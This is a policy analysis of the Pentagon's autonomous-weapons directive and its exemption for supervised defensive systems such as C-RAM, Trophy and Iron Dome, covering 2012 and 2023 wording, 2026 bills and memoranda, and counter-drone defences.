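Before development, the officials check that the design lets people exercise judgement over the use of force, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they check whether the tests were realistic, whether operators understand the controls, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its software, missions, surroundings or targets go beyond what the officials approved.

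Many of the same standards apply to exempt weapons, but the service that wants the weapon applies them itself.

| Requirement | Weapon under senior review | Exempt weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Senior approval | Before formal development and again before fielding | None |
| Testing | Realistic tests, with further tests after changes | The same |
| Legal review | Required, in coordination with the Pentagon's general counsel | Required, but without automatic coordination with the general counsel |
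| Operators | Certified training and understandable controls | The same |
| Human judgement | The design must allow "appropriate levels", and senior officials verify this | The design must meet the same standard, without that verification |
| Record | Request for approval | Written finding that an exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding |

The exemption therefore removes a second review by senior officials outside the service. For point defences, the most important part lost may be the check on risks to people and objects other than the target, because the Directive spells out that check only in its instructions for the senior review. The main dangers of these weapons are falling fragments and injury to soldiers standing beside a tank. The legal review should consider such risks, and the Directive's definition of an unintended engagement includes unacceptable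 collateral damage. But no senior official outside the service has to confirm that the design and planned use keep the risks low enough.

Programme staff who are unsure whether their weapon qualifies for the exemption can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice, but they don't have to. The Directive also doesn't require the department to publish its findings that a weapon is exempt.

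A weapon that is not exempt can still avoid the review through a waiver, which any of the reviewing officials may request from the deputy secretary of defense in urgent cases. The Department of Defense's 2012 text expressly barred waiving the legal review. The 2023 text dropped that restriction, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to review every weapon's legality. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on waivers among the notable provisions of the fiscal 2026 defense act.

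### Does a person have to approve every shot?

DoD Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, as CSIS has pointed out. Many people mistakenly believe that Pentagon policy requires a person to authorise an engagement at some point in the decision cycle, and an Army colonel who worked on defences against small drones said so in 2021.

The 2012 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, which was in force at the time, supports CSIS. It set out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which would have been pointless if a person had to consent to every shot. It also exempted some autonomous defensive weapons from that procedure.

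The confusion probably comes from the requirement that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This applies to every weapon the Directive covers, exempt or not. It governs how engineers design the weapon and does not specify when a person must decide. Just Security explains that it does not demand constant control and has no agreed definition. In 2016, US diplomats defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. A commander can therefore exercise judgement by authorising automatic mode before a barrage, and designers can do so by limiting a gun's targets to falling shells.

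This flexibility makes sense for weapons as different as a homing missile and a tank's protection system, but it also makes the standard hard to enforce. Nobody has set a minimum level of human judgment, so a critic who thinks a weapon allows too little has no fixed threshold to measure it against.

The colonel may still have correctly described what crews were allowed to do. Rules of engagement and standing orders can be stricter than the Directive, and in Army accounts, soldiers approve C-RAM's targets. But commanders can relax such orders much more easily than the Pentagon can rewrite a directive.

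### The exemption, phrase by phrase

DoD Directive 3000.09 exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defences of bases and crewed vehicles, supervised defences of unmanned vehicles, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects. The exemption for bases and crewed vehicles matters most for C-RAM, Trophy and Iron Dome.

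An "operator-supervised" weapon must allow operators to end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable, so a weapon with nobody able to intervene would need the review. The 2012 directive defined an operator as a person who operates a weapon system, and the 2023 version added a person who operates a platform, such as a tank. That makes it easier to count a tank's ordinary crew as Trophy's supervisors.

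The Directive takes its definition of "materiel" in "materiel targets" from the department's dictionary, where it means military equipment in general. Shells, missiles and drones clearly qualify. Crewed aircraft are also equipment, so the phrase does not plainly rule out automatic fire at them, such as those Patriot hit by mistake in 2003. It does rule out selecting the mortar team that launched a shell, because they are people.

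The Directive does not define "local defense." The term suggests protecting a particular place or vehicle rather than a whole region, but it sets no distance. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's 2026 bill would define the term.

The weapon must also "intercept" an attempted attack. This includes shooting down a rocket in flight but not destroying its launcher the day before, even to protect the same base.

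The attack must be "time-critical or saturation", so either condition is enough. A single grenade fired at a tank qualifies because of its speed, and dozens of slow drones could qualify because of their number. A single slow drone is harder to justify under either condition. Suppose a drone flies at 40 m/s, the radar detects it 4 km away, and the gun must hit it 1 km away. The crew has (4,000 − 1,000)/40 = 75 seconds, minus a few seconds for tracking and firing. An operator could examine the target carefully in that time, so speed would be a poor reason for leaving the decision to the computer. But the Directive doesn't specify how few seconds or how many targets are required, and a military service could argue that any drone close to a base is time-critical.

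Finally, people have to be present, either at a fixed installation or aboard a vehicle, ship or aircraft. An unattended depot would not qualify under this clause, however valuable its contents. The condition reflects the strongest reason for automatic fire, which is that people may die if the response is delayed.

These limits continue to apply after the purchase. Combatant commanders, who run US operations worldwide, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon outside the terms of the exemption without specific approval. A crew that used an automatic gun against people without that approval would breach the Directive, even if the gun had been properly exempted. The rule depends on commanders noticing and reporting such uses, because the weapon has not gone through a senior review that could have set further conditions.

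### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The exemption has been in the Directive since it was first issued. The Department of Defense did not change it in the 2017 update, which mainly revised titles and references but also removed a sentence under which the Directive could have expired in November 2022. In 2023, the Department rewrote the exemption and added the clause on unmanned vehicles.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
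|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Permitted targets | Any target except humans | Materiel targets |
| Bases | Static defence of "manned installations" | Static defence of installations with personnel, including networked defence by a weapon located elsewhere |
| Crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft | Onboard defence | Onboard defence, networked defence, or both |
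| Unmanned vehicles and vessels | No exemption for supervised autonomous weapons that defend them | Exempt if operationally deployed |
| Written finding that a weapon is exempt | Not required | Required before formal development and again before fielding |

The change from "human" to "operator" makes little difference, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person. The new wording on targets also changes less than it seems to. Under the 2012 text, a service could have argued that a weapon firing at a crewed aircraft had selected the aircraft rather than the pilot, and under the 2023 text it can argue that the aircraft is materiel.

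Networked defence is a bigger change for crewed vehicles. In 2012, the exemption covered only a weapon aboard the vehicle it defended. It now also covers a weapon on one vehicle that defends another, and a launcher that protects a base from some distance away. "Local" must therefore refer to what the weapon defends rather than where the weapon is.

A network lets the best-placed launcher fire and lets a truck without its own protection rely on a nearby tank. But it weakens one of the reasons for accepting automatic fire, that operators beside the weapon could override it by hand. A networked supervisor may be kilometres away, unable to see the people around the launcher and dependent on a radio link to stop it.

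The clause on unmanned vehicles is also broader because, although it requires supervision and materiel targets, it does not mention local defence, interception, or time-critical or saturation attacks. Read literally, it could cover a supervised weapon that fires at a single slow target to protect an unmanned boat, although the same shot in defence of a crewed ship might not qualify.

The 2023 text also left out a safeguard for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. The 2012 version required designs that kept these weapons from selecting new targets by themselves after losing communications. The 2023 text instead requires all the weapons it covers to stop or get further input from an operator if they cannot complete an engagement as the commander and operator intended. This should often have the same effect, but it leaves more room to argue that the commander intended the weapon to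 carry on.

The 2012 text required developers to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The 2023 glossary adds that this means reducing the risk to an acceptable level while still completing the mission, and does not mean never engaging targets. The clarification is reasonable for a defensive weapon, which has to fire to stop incoming shells, but it also allows developers to accept some risk of hitting the wrong thing.

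### C-RAM, Trophy and Iron Dome under the exemption

When a soldier approves each of C-RAM's targets, the gun is a semi-autonomous weapon. The software may find, track and rank shells and time the burst, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The Department of Defense sets no minimum time for that decision, so a two-second confirmation can count as selecting the target, but the weapon's controls must allow the operator to make an informed decision.

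However, if the Army also intends crews to use C-RAM's automatic mode, the gun no longer counts as semi-autonomous for approval and has to qualify for the base defence exemption instead. It easily qualifies during a barrage, since the shells are objects, the base has people in it and there are too many targets to approve one by one. Because the gun is exempt from senior review either way, the Army could stop asking soldiers to approve targets during barrages without triggering one.

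The Directive appears to cover C-RAM, even though it excludes unguided munitions and the gun fires unguided rounds. The weapon system also includes the radar and computer that choose the target, and the drafters would have had little need to exempt base defences if guns like this already fell outside the Directive. C-RAM reached Iraq seven years before the Directive existed, so only a later modification could lead to a review. New software for shooting at drones would probably stay within the exemption, but software that automatically returned fire at a mortar team would fall outside it.

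Trophy has no practical mode in which the crew approves each shot, so on a crewed tank it needs the exemption for onboard defence. The incoming missile is an object, the tank has people aboard and the attack is time-critical, so only the requirement for supervision is difficult to meet. The Army bought Trophy as a finished Israeli product, so formal development was already over and only the approval before fielding could have mattered. The Army may have had good reasons for its classification, but the 2012 text, which applied to the purchase, did not require a written finding that a weapon was exempt.

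The exemption would not cover a tank's machine gun if software fired it automatically at the launch point that Trophy calculates, because the gun would be attacking people rather than intercepting a missile.

The US Army bought two Iron Dome batteries in 2019. A battery operates semi-autonomously if an American officer approves each launch. In automatic mode, it would have to fall under the exemption for base defence, which fits a battery protecting an American base from rockets. The directive's 2023 wording makes clear that this exemption includes launchers some distance from the base.

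It is less clear whether the exemption covers a battery protecting a town. The Directive does not define "installation", but in military usage the word normally means a base, port or similar facility. A city may therefore not count as an installation with personnel, even though it has far more people in it than most bases. If it does not, an American commander who wanted to defend an allied city in automatic mode might need senior approval. The commander could avoid the question by having officers approve each launch, but this would not be feasible in a saturation attack.

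### Supervising a shot that nobody can stop

Whether Trophy counts as supervised depends on how one reads the definition. If an operator must be able to stop the engagement that is going wrong, Trophy does not qualify, because the shot is over in a fraction of a second. If an operator need only be able to stop the weapon before a series of engagements causes too much damage, Trophy can qualify, because the crew can switch it off after the first bad shot.

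The harm done before the crew intervenes is

H = h(1 + λτ)

- h is the average harm from one wrong shot.
- λ is the number of further wrong shots per second while the fault lasts.
- τ is the number of seconds the crew needs to notice the fault and switch the system off.

In an invented example, soldiers are walking beside the tank and each wrong shot kills 0.1 people on average, so h is 0.1. A fault makes the system fire wrongly every five seconds, and the crew takes 20 seconds to switch it off. Then H is 0.1 × (1 + 0.2 × 20), or 0.5 deaths. If the crew reacts in five seconds, H falls to 0.2. Even the fastest crew cannot prevent the first wrong shot, so H cannot fall below h. On the looser reading, Trophy therefore counts as supervised only if the Pentagon considers the harm from one wrong shot acceptable.

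The condition is easy to meet in open country, where h is close to zero, but much harder to meet beside a squad of infantry. A tank may move between these situations in a few minutes, but the definition concerns the weapon's design, which stays the same.

The directive's wording gives each reading some support. Its definition of an autonomous weapon describes supervised weapons as ones whose operators can "override operation of the weapon system", which an off switch lets them do. The exemption also mentions time-critical attacks on crewed vehicles, and anti-tank missile attacks are among the most time-critical. But the definition of a supervised weapon refers to terminating engagements, and it expressly includes cases in which the weapon has failed. The reference to time-critical attacks would still serve a purpose on the strict reading, because it would cover naval guns that give a supervisor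 a few seconds to veto a shot.

The looser reading, which counts an off switch as supervision, is probably closer to what the drafters intended, since it would be odd to exempt the defence of crewed vehicles but exclude the fastest weapons built for that purpose. However, it allows a system to be called "supervised" even if no one can prevent a mistake. Under the strict reading, Trophy would go to senior officials, who could still approve it after considering the danger to infantry and civilians. A separate exemption for vehicle protection, with its own conditions on where and when crews may switch the system on, would describe the weapon more accurately than either reading.

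### Attempts to change the rule in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it required the Pentagon to rewrite the Directive, and Just Security adds that the deadline was 90 days later, on 3 September. The memorandum's general aim was to speed up the military's use of AI, so the exemptions seemed more likely to grow than to shrink.

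Just Security argued that the Directive needed clearer definitions rather than a complete overhaul. It suggested, among other things, explaining how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be. In its example, drones are sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that breaks up before they arrive, and it is unclear whether they may hunt for the individual tanks. A clearer definition could also settle whether a C-RAM operator's approval of a barrage as a group covers shells that appear afterward.

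No revised Directive seems to have appeared by early December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November about a planned headquarters for the military's drone efforts. The reported deadlines cover career fields for robotics, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not a new Directive. This omission is only weak evidence that the policy was unchanged, because a memo about a new command need not mention a policy revision, and the Pentagon could have changed the policy without publishing it.

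Meanwhile, the department has put pressure on other approvals. On 5 November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The memo still requires legal reviews and does not change the Directive's exemption, but it could affect the checks that exempt weapons still have to pass. An official who wants more testing now has to explain the risk of waiting, while the memo as reported does not require a similar record of the risks of approving a weapon too soon. Recording the risk of delay is sensible in itself, since a base without defences is also in danger.

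Several senators proposed putting rules into law. Liang attributes their interest to unease about the administration's changes to AI policy, including Hegseth's January instruction that companies accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) on 4 June. Section 9 protects weapons "designed to intercept incoming threats where human supervision remains part of the operational design". This is broader in some respects than the Directive's exemption, because it does not mention materiel targets, local defence, or very fast or very large attacks. Unlike the exemption, however, it only prevents anyone from reading the bill as a ban on such weapons, which remain subject to the bill's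 other requirements.

Those requirements include records of how the weapon selected its targets and a central collection of reports on failures and near misses. Both would help with weapons whose mistakes are hard for outsiders to study. The bill would also require the Pentagon's test office to certify any weapon "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision" before it is fielded. Before certification, an independent team would have to try to jam, deceive or otherwise manipulate the weapon. It is unclear whether this requirement covers C-RAM, because a gun in automatic mode can fire with nobody watching, although the Army intends someone to watch.

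The bill's effect on Trophy depends largely on a qualification it repeats. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon and stop its use of force "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that the design of a vehicle protection system makes stopping a single shot inappropriate, because any delay would defeat the system's purpose. Kelly's bill would therefore probably leave Trophy's automatic fire unchanged but improve the records of what the system did.

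Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or S. 4697, followed on 8 June. It would write a version of the senior review into law for weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets. The bill adopts an existing legal definition of AI that covers many systems that make predictions or decisions, so older air defence software might count as AI. It would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. The option of covering a class matters for Trophy, because a commander can take responsibility for switching the system on but cannot decide on each shot.

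Section 4(e) of Schiff's bill would keep the exemption for supervised defences, but restore the review where the engagement zone covers densely populated areas. This condition would address a danger that the Directive's exemption does not address. A gun that needed no approval at a remote desert base would probably need it at an embassy in Baghdad. The condition would be harder to apply to a tank, whose engagement zone moves with it. Officials would have to either review Trophy before anyone knew where the tanks would fight, or bar its use in towns, where crews may need it most.

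Schiff's bill also restores two older protections. It would bar unmanned weapons from selecting new targets after losing communications, as the 2012 Directive did for semi-autonomous weapons. It also defines an unintended engagement by the damage that results, which addresses Human Rights Watch's concern about the 2023 wording. Schiff's bill and S. 4656, another 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, both treat supervised weapons as autonomous, as the Directive does.

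The annual defense act is more likely to pass than these separate bills, because Congress normally passes one each year. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve a draft that includes rules on autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Liang reports that the rules largely follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and borrow substantially from Kelly's. The rules would write the Directive's existing review process into law, require designs that let operators supervise and stop a weapon, and create a collection of incident reports.

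Putting the review into law would make it harder for the Pentagon to weaken the review on its own. It would also add work for the test office, whose budget the Pentagon had just proposed cutting by two-thirds. A legal duty to test weapons realistically is less useful if that office has too few people to check the tests.

The House version instructs the Pentagon to update the Directive and consider many of the same issues, but it gives fewer details and leaves more for the department to decide. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a provision that would require guidelines for AI that supports or influences decisions about using force, including recommendations to engage. This could affect systems that leave the final decision to a person, such as an Iron Dome battery whose software proposes a launch, if the Pentagon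 counted that software as AI.

The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before over the war in Iran, not over the rules on autonomous weapons. The act does not appear to have become law by early December. In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, still referred to it by its Senate bill number, S. 4784.

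## From munitions to drones and unmanned vehicles

A gun's software can treat a falling mortar shell as hostile because of the way it moves, but a drone's movement is much weaker evidence of hostility. A drone hovering outside the fence isn't getting closer, and one circling the base isn't on course to hit it, so both would fail Phalanx's tests. A small quadcopter also flies at about the speed of a bird, so speed does little to distinguish them. Engineers who want the gun to stop drones have to loosen these tests or add others. Looser tests would also accept birds, hobbyists' drones and the army's own drones as targets. Israel's air defences have shot down several Israeli Skylark drones by mistake.

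The computer can predict roughly where a shell will land from its arc, but it can't predict where a drone will end up. A drone flying at 20 m/s could be anywhere within 1,200 metres of its present position a minute later.

Some drones only carry out surveillance. Guidance that Defense Secretary Hegseth signed in December 2025 treats unauthorised surveillance of certain military sites in the United States as a threat, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that it also lets commanders act against drones beyond the base's fence. According to The Debrief, commanders judge the threat by the "totality of circumstances". That could include who is probably flying the drone and what it carries, which a test of speed and path cannot reveal. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on the guidance, leaves the decision to the discretion of "commanders on the ground".

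These judgements come up often. SOFX's *Pentagon Expands U.S. Base Commanders' Authority to Counter Drone Threats* reports 230 drone incidents at military installations between September 2023 and September 2024. It also quotes the head of US Northern Command as seeing one or two incursions a day, which would be 365 to 730 a year. The figures may cover different periods, and both are for incursions rather than attacks.

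The guidance widens what counts as a threat, but the Directive's exemption for bases covers only intercepting attempted attacks. A drone that photographs a runway is not attacking it, so a gun designed to shoot down such drones automatically would probably need senior review, even though a commander could lawfully order the same shot.

### How much time a drone leaves

The earlier formula for the decision window also works for drones that fly straight at their target. The distances and speeds here are illustrative. The base has a C-RAM gun, and the tank has an active protection system that needs no tracking time, which is the best case.

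| | Drone approaching a base | Drone diving at a tank, detected early | Drone diving at a tank, detected late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection distance D | 2,000 m | 500 m | 100 m |
| Meeting distance d | 500 m | 15 m | 15 m |
| Speed v | 20 m/s | 30 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Time to meeting point | 75 s | 16 s | 2.8 s |
| Decision window W | about 70 s | about 16 s | under 3 s |

At the base, an operator has time to look at the drone through a camera and ask whether anyone nearby is flying one, so L, the loss avoided by firing at once instead of waiting for approval, is close to zero. If L is zero, the threshold p* = (W + c)/(L + W), where W now means the harm done by a wrong shot, is greater than 1. Automatic fire at a single slow drone is then never justified, however high the software's confidence.

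A swarm can leave too little time for one operator to check every drone. If 30 drones arrive together and each check takes 10 seconds, one person can check seven before it is too late to engage the rest. The base would therefore need five operators, but a C-RAM cell has only four people in total. The crew could approve targets in groups, but they might then shoot down a friendly drone returning through the swarm.

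The time a tank crew has to decide depends on how early the radar finds the drone. Sixteen seconds is enough for a careful look, but three allows at best a hurried confirmation by someone already watching the screen. Even three seconds is about ten times what a crew has against a rocket-propelled grenade, so a vehicle system could in principle require approval before firing at some drones and fire automatically at grenades.

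### Trophy's upgrade and a purpose-built gun

In October 2024, Rafael announced an upgrade to Trophy that it said could stop drones and missiles attacking from above. The War Zone describes a company video in which the system intercepts a target drone that had passed overhead. The video shows large blasts, which could come from extra interceptors, an explosive charge or the targets themselves. Rafael declined to say how the upgrade works or when it first added the capability to Trophy.

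The uncertainty about the blasts matters to soldiers on foot because the original Trophy fires metal in one direction, while an added explosive charge could endanger people all around the tank. Trophy also normally holds fire when a missile is going to pass over the turret. Rafael probably had to add a different firing criterion, which it has not published, to stop a drone that passes overhead and then turns or drops a grenade.

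AI may help active protection systems counter drones. *AI Supercharges Rafael’s TROPHY Active Protection System*, an undated trade article by Egozi, reports that Rafael has built AI into Trophy's detection, classification and interception, with particular attention to attacks from above. Rafael says the software combines data from several sensors and shortens the time between detecting a threat and hitting it. The article gives no error rates and no comparison with the older software.

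Adding AI doesn't change the crew's role, because they never approved individual shots, but it could make the system harder to check. A commander can read a speed limit and work out roughly what will pass it, but nobody can do this with a trained classifier, so confidence in the classifier has to come from tests with birds, friendly drones and debris. Rafael hasn't released results from any such tests, and the Pentagon's test office has published none for Trophy against drones.

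Egozi reports a contract worth about €330 million to fit Trophy to Leopard 2 A8 tanks for Lithuania, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Croatia. The order shows confidence in Trophy as a whole, but it is poor evidence for the drone function because the article does not specify which version the four countries will receive.

Bullfrog, a gun turret from the Texas company Allen Control Systems, was designed from the start to shoot down drones. A camera and software aim an ordinary 7.62 mm machine gun. The company demonstrated it at a Pentagon technology trial in August 2024, and company footage shows it shooting down small drones with a few shots. The footage doesn't give the number of attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Jared Keller reported in Wired that year that the turret could technically fire by itself but that the company had kept an operator in the loop.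 Ordinary bullets lack the self-destruct mechanism of C-RAM's rounds, so those that miss fall to the ground intact.

### Buying, deploying and firing

Several American measures in 2026 aimed to get weapons like these into service faster. Press accounts tend to conflate permission to buy a weapon, permission to deploy it, and permission to let it fire without approval, which are legally separate.

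Section 111 of a May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Army 180 days to set standards for defending its ground vehicles against small drones. The section covers "networked and autonomous" equipment with weapons "capable of neutralizing threats with minimal operator intervention". The full committee or the House may have changed the wording since.

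"Minimal" is broad enough to cover both one button press that approves fire at a whole swarm and a supervisor who only watches. The draft calls for equipment that can work this way but doesn't authorise any crew to use it that way, and it doesn't change the Directive's exemptions. It requires vehicles of different types to share data but sets no standard for recognising friendly drones or protecting nearby soldiers. The Secretary of the Army could add such standards but would not have to.

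The draft also calls for "sensor-to-shooter handoffs", in which one vehicle detects the drone and another shoots it. This helps a vehicle when a building blocks its view. But if the first vehicle's software mislabels a friendly drone, the mistake passes to a crew who may have no independent view of the drone. Something similar may have happened with Patriot in 2003. According to Central Command, reports from two batteries reinforced each other's error.

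The autumn memoranda deal with paperwork. The first, dated 28 September, told officials to treat delay in approving counter-drone equipment as an operational risk, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), which reproduces a department release, lists the main changes:

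- Legal reviews should generally take 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need.
- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials may give interim or conditional approval when tests support a low or manageable risk.
- If an official has not acted after 30 days, whoever made the request notifies Hegseth's office. Silence does not count as approval.

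The corrected version of 5 November requires officials to report each delay or denial to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force as a "risk of inaction". Vincent reports that the stated corrections concerned which lawyers handle the reviews.

| Measure | What it makes easier | Effect on automatic fire |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland guidance, December 2025 | Acting against more kinds of drone, further from the base | None stated; commanders judge the threat |
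| Section 111, draft of May 2026 | Buying and fielding compatible vehicle defences | Asks for equipment capable of it, without authorising its use |
| Memoranda, September and November 2026 | Approving software, radio frequencies, safety and legality | None directly; the September release leaves the rules for operational use unchanged |

So none of these measures lets a gun fire at drones without approval, but they could influence how carefully the Pentagon examines a gun that does. Ten days is a short time for a lawyer to assess a classifier that has to tell a hostile drone from a hobbyist's, particularly if the maker supplies little test data. Reusing an earlier safety review is sensible when the use is the same, but somebody has to notice when it isn't, because a gun that was safe at a desert range may not be safe beside a suburb.

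By contrast, *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* (Singsit, 2026) reports that five federal departments agreed in November on a process for evaluating counter-drone technology before they deploy it.

### When nobody is aboard

The best reason for letting a tank's protection system fire automatically is that people inside may die if it waits. That reason does not apply to the weapons that the Directive exempted in 2023, which defend unmanned vehicles and so protect only the vehicle.

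In the earlier example of a tank in open country, with $10 million counted as equivalent to one death, automatic fire made sense if the chance of a real threat was above 1.2%. If the tank is replaced with an empty robot worth $1 million, L falls from 0.9 to 0.09 and the threshold rises to 0.011/0.091, or 12%. With infantry around the robot, each shot kills 0.1 people on average, which is more than the 0.09 it saves, so firing is not justified even when the grenade is certainly real. This changes if people depend on the robot, for instance if it is carrying wounded soldiers, but the exemption applies whether or not anyone depends on it.

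Drones and unmanned vehicles also have nobody aboard to supervise, and a remote operator depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam. The 2023 clause on networked defence raises the same problem. Breaking Defense reads it as allowing a weapon to fire when the network has failed and no supervisor is on site. That seems too generous, because an operator-supervised weapon must by definition have an operator who can intervene, and the Directive requires weapons to stop or seek further input if they cannot complete an engagement as intended. But the Directive doesn't limit how long contact can be lost, so a developer might still argue that a few seconds without it do not end supervision.

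Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, raised a different objection soon after the new text appeared. Breaking Defense quotes Kallenborn as saying that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". In enemy territory, almost any weapon on a drone could count as defending it. Kallenborn's example is a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon for self-defence. If it wandered near a formation of enemy tanks, it could fight them even though no senior official had reviewed the cannon.

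The exemption allows only materiel targets, so the robot may not select people, but Kallenborn answers that tanks usually have people inside. The limit also has an odd result, since the robot may automatically shoot down an incoming rocket, and perhaps destroy a tank with several people aboard, but may not fire at the lone soldier who launched the rocket. A supply robot is at least as likely to meet such a soldier as to meet a tank.

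A better reply is that "defending" should mean responding to a threat to the vehicle, and commanders must keep exempt weapons within the terms of the exemption. On that reading, a robot that opened fire on parked tanks would be attacking, regardless of its gun's intended purpose. But the clause doesn't require the enemy to have attacked first, and unlike the exemption for crewed vehicles, it doesn't mention interception.

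The gap is wider for aircraft. Suppose a drone flies over enemy territory with missiles that automatically strike any radar tracking it, while an operator watches from far away. A radar that guides missiles is materiel and a real threat to the drone, yet the drone would be doing much the same job as Harpy, the standard example of an offensive autonomous weapon. A planner could route the drone past radars the military wanted to destroy, and that decision would be offensive even if each shot were defensive.

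The exemption for crewed vehicles requires that an attack already be under way. Extending that requirement to robots would close most of this gap with little loss of protection, because they could still shoot at incoming missiles and diving drones.

### Does automatic defence lead to automatic attack?

Critics of autonomous weapons sometimes treat missile defences as a first step, after which militaries grow used to automatic fire and extend it to attack. This could happen if engineers reused defensive software in offensive weapons, or if officials cited a defensive weapon's record to approve an offensive one. Either would leave evidence, but the fact that a country bought attack drones after automatic defences is not enough, because almost every large military has done both.

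The timing gives the claim little support. Just Security dates Harpy's capability to the early 1990s, well before Trophy or Iron Dome entered service in Israel, though after the US Navy deployed Phalanx. By 2015, dozens of countries had automatic defences, and the United States had relied on one for 35 years. Yet according to Just Security, there were no known reports as of July 2026 that the US military had authorised a fully autonomous offensive weapon for deployment. The Pentagon has not said that it has no such weapons, and its projects include armed autonomous jet skis that could eventually qualify.

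The evidence from the review process dates from 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. Either no service had proposed a weapon that needed it, or any that did had received waivers. By 2023, the department would no longer comment on specific weapons.

Other countries may have gone further. Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous attack drone, and it can reportedly find and strike targets without an operator. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link, but the manufacturer disputes that the drones chose their own targets.

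Neither case shows the influence of missile defence, and jamming is a simpler explanation for the V2U. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish the attack alone is more useful. Ukraine had the same problem in June 2025, when it sent small drones against airfields deep inside Russia. Its operators still selected the final target groups, but the drones could carry on after losing the signal. These drones also need software that recognises vehicles or aircraft by sight, which has little in common with a program that checks a shell's path against preset numbers.

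That difference is shrinking. A defence that has to recognise drones needs software that sorts objects by appearance, and such software would be easier to adapt for attack. The House draft that contains section 111 would also set baseline standards for "aided target recognition" on the military's own small drones. "Aided" suggests that a person still decides, but defensive guns and attack drones may come to use the same tools.

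One Pentagon portfolio manager now covers both offensive and defensive unmanned systems, according to Vincent, and a planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin limited operations by October 2027. Its approved mission, which Vincent quotes, is largely to build unmanned systems quickly and cheaply. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft defense bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI while requiring supervision. These arrangements make it easier for habits and software to spread between defensive and offensive systems, but they also show that officials want offensive autonomy for its own sake and may not need a defensive precedent.

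The best support for the claim is the Directive's own text. The 2023 clause extended the exemption to robots that a commander can send towards an enemy, without requiring that the weapon be intercepting an attack. This moves the exemption from defence towards offence, although nobody has shown that a military has used it that way. The place to look for evidence would be the written findings that particular weapons are exempt, but the Pentagon doesn't have to publish them.
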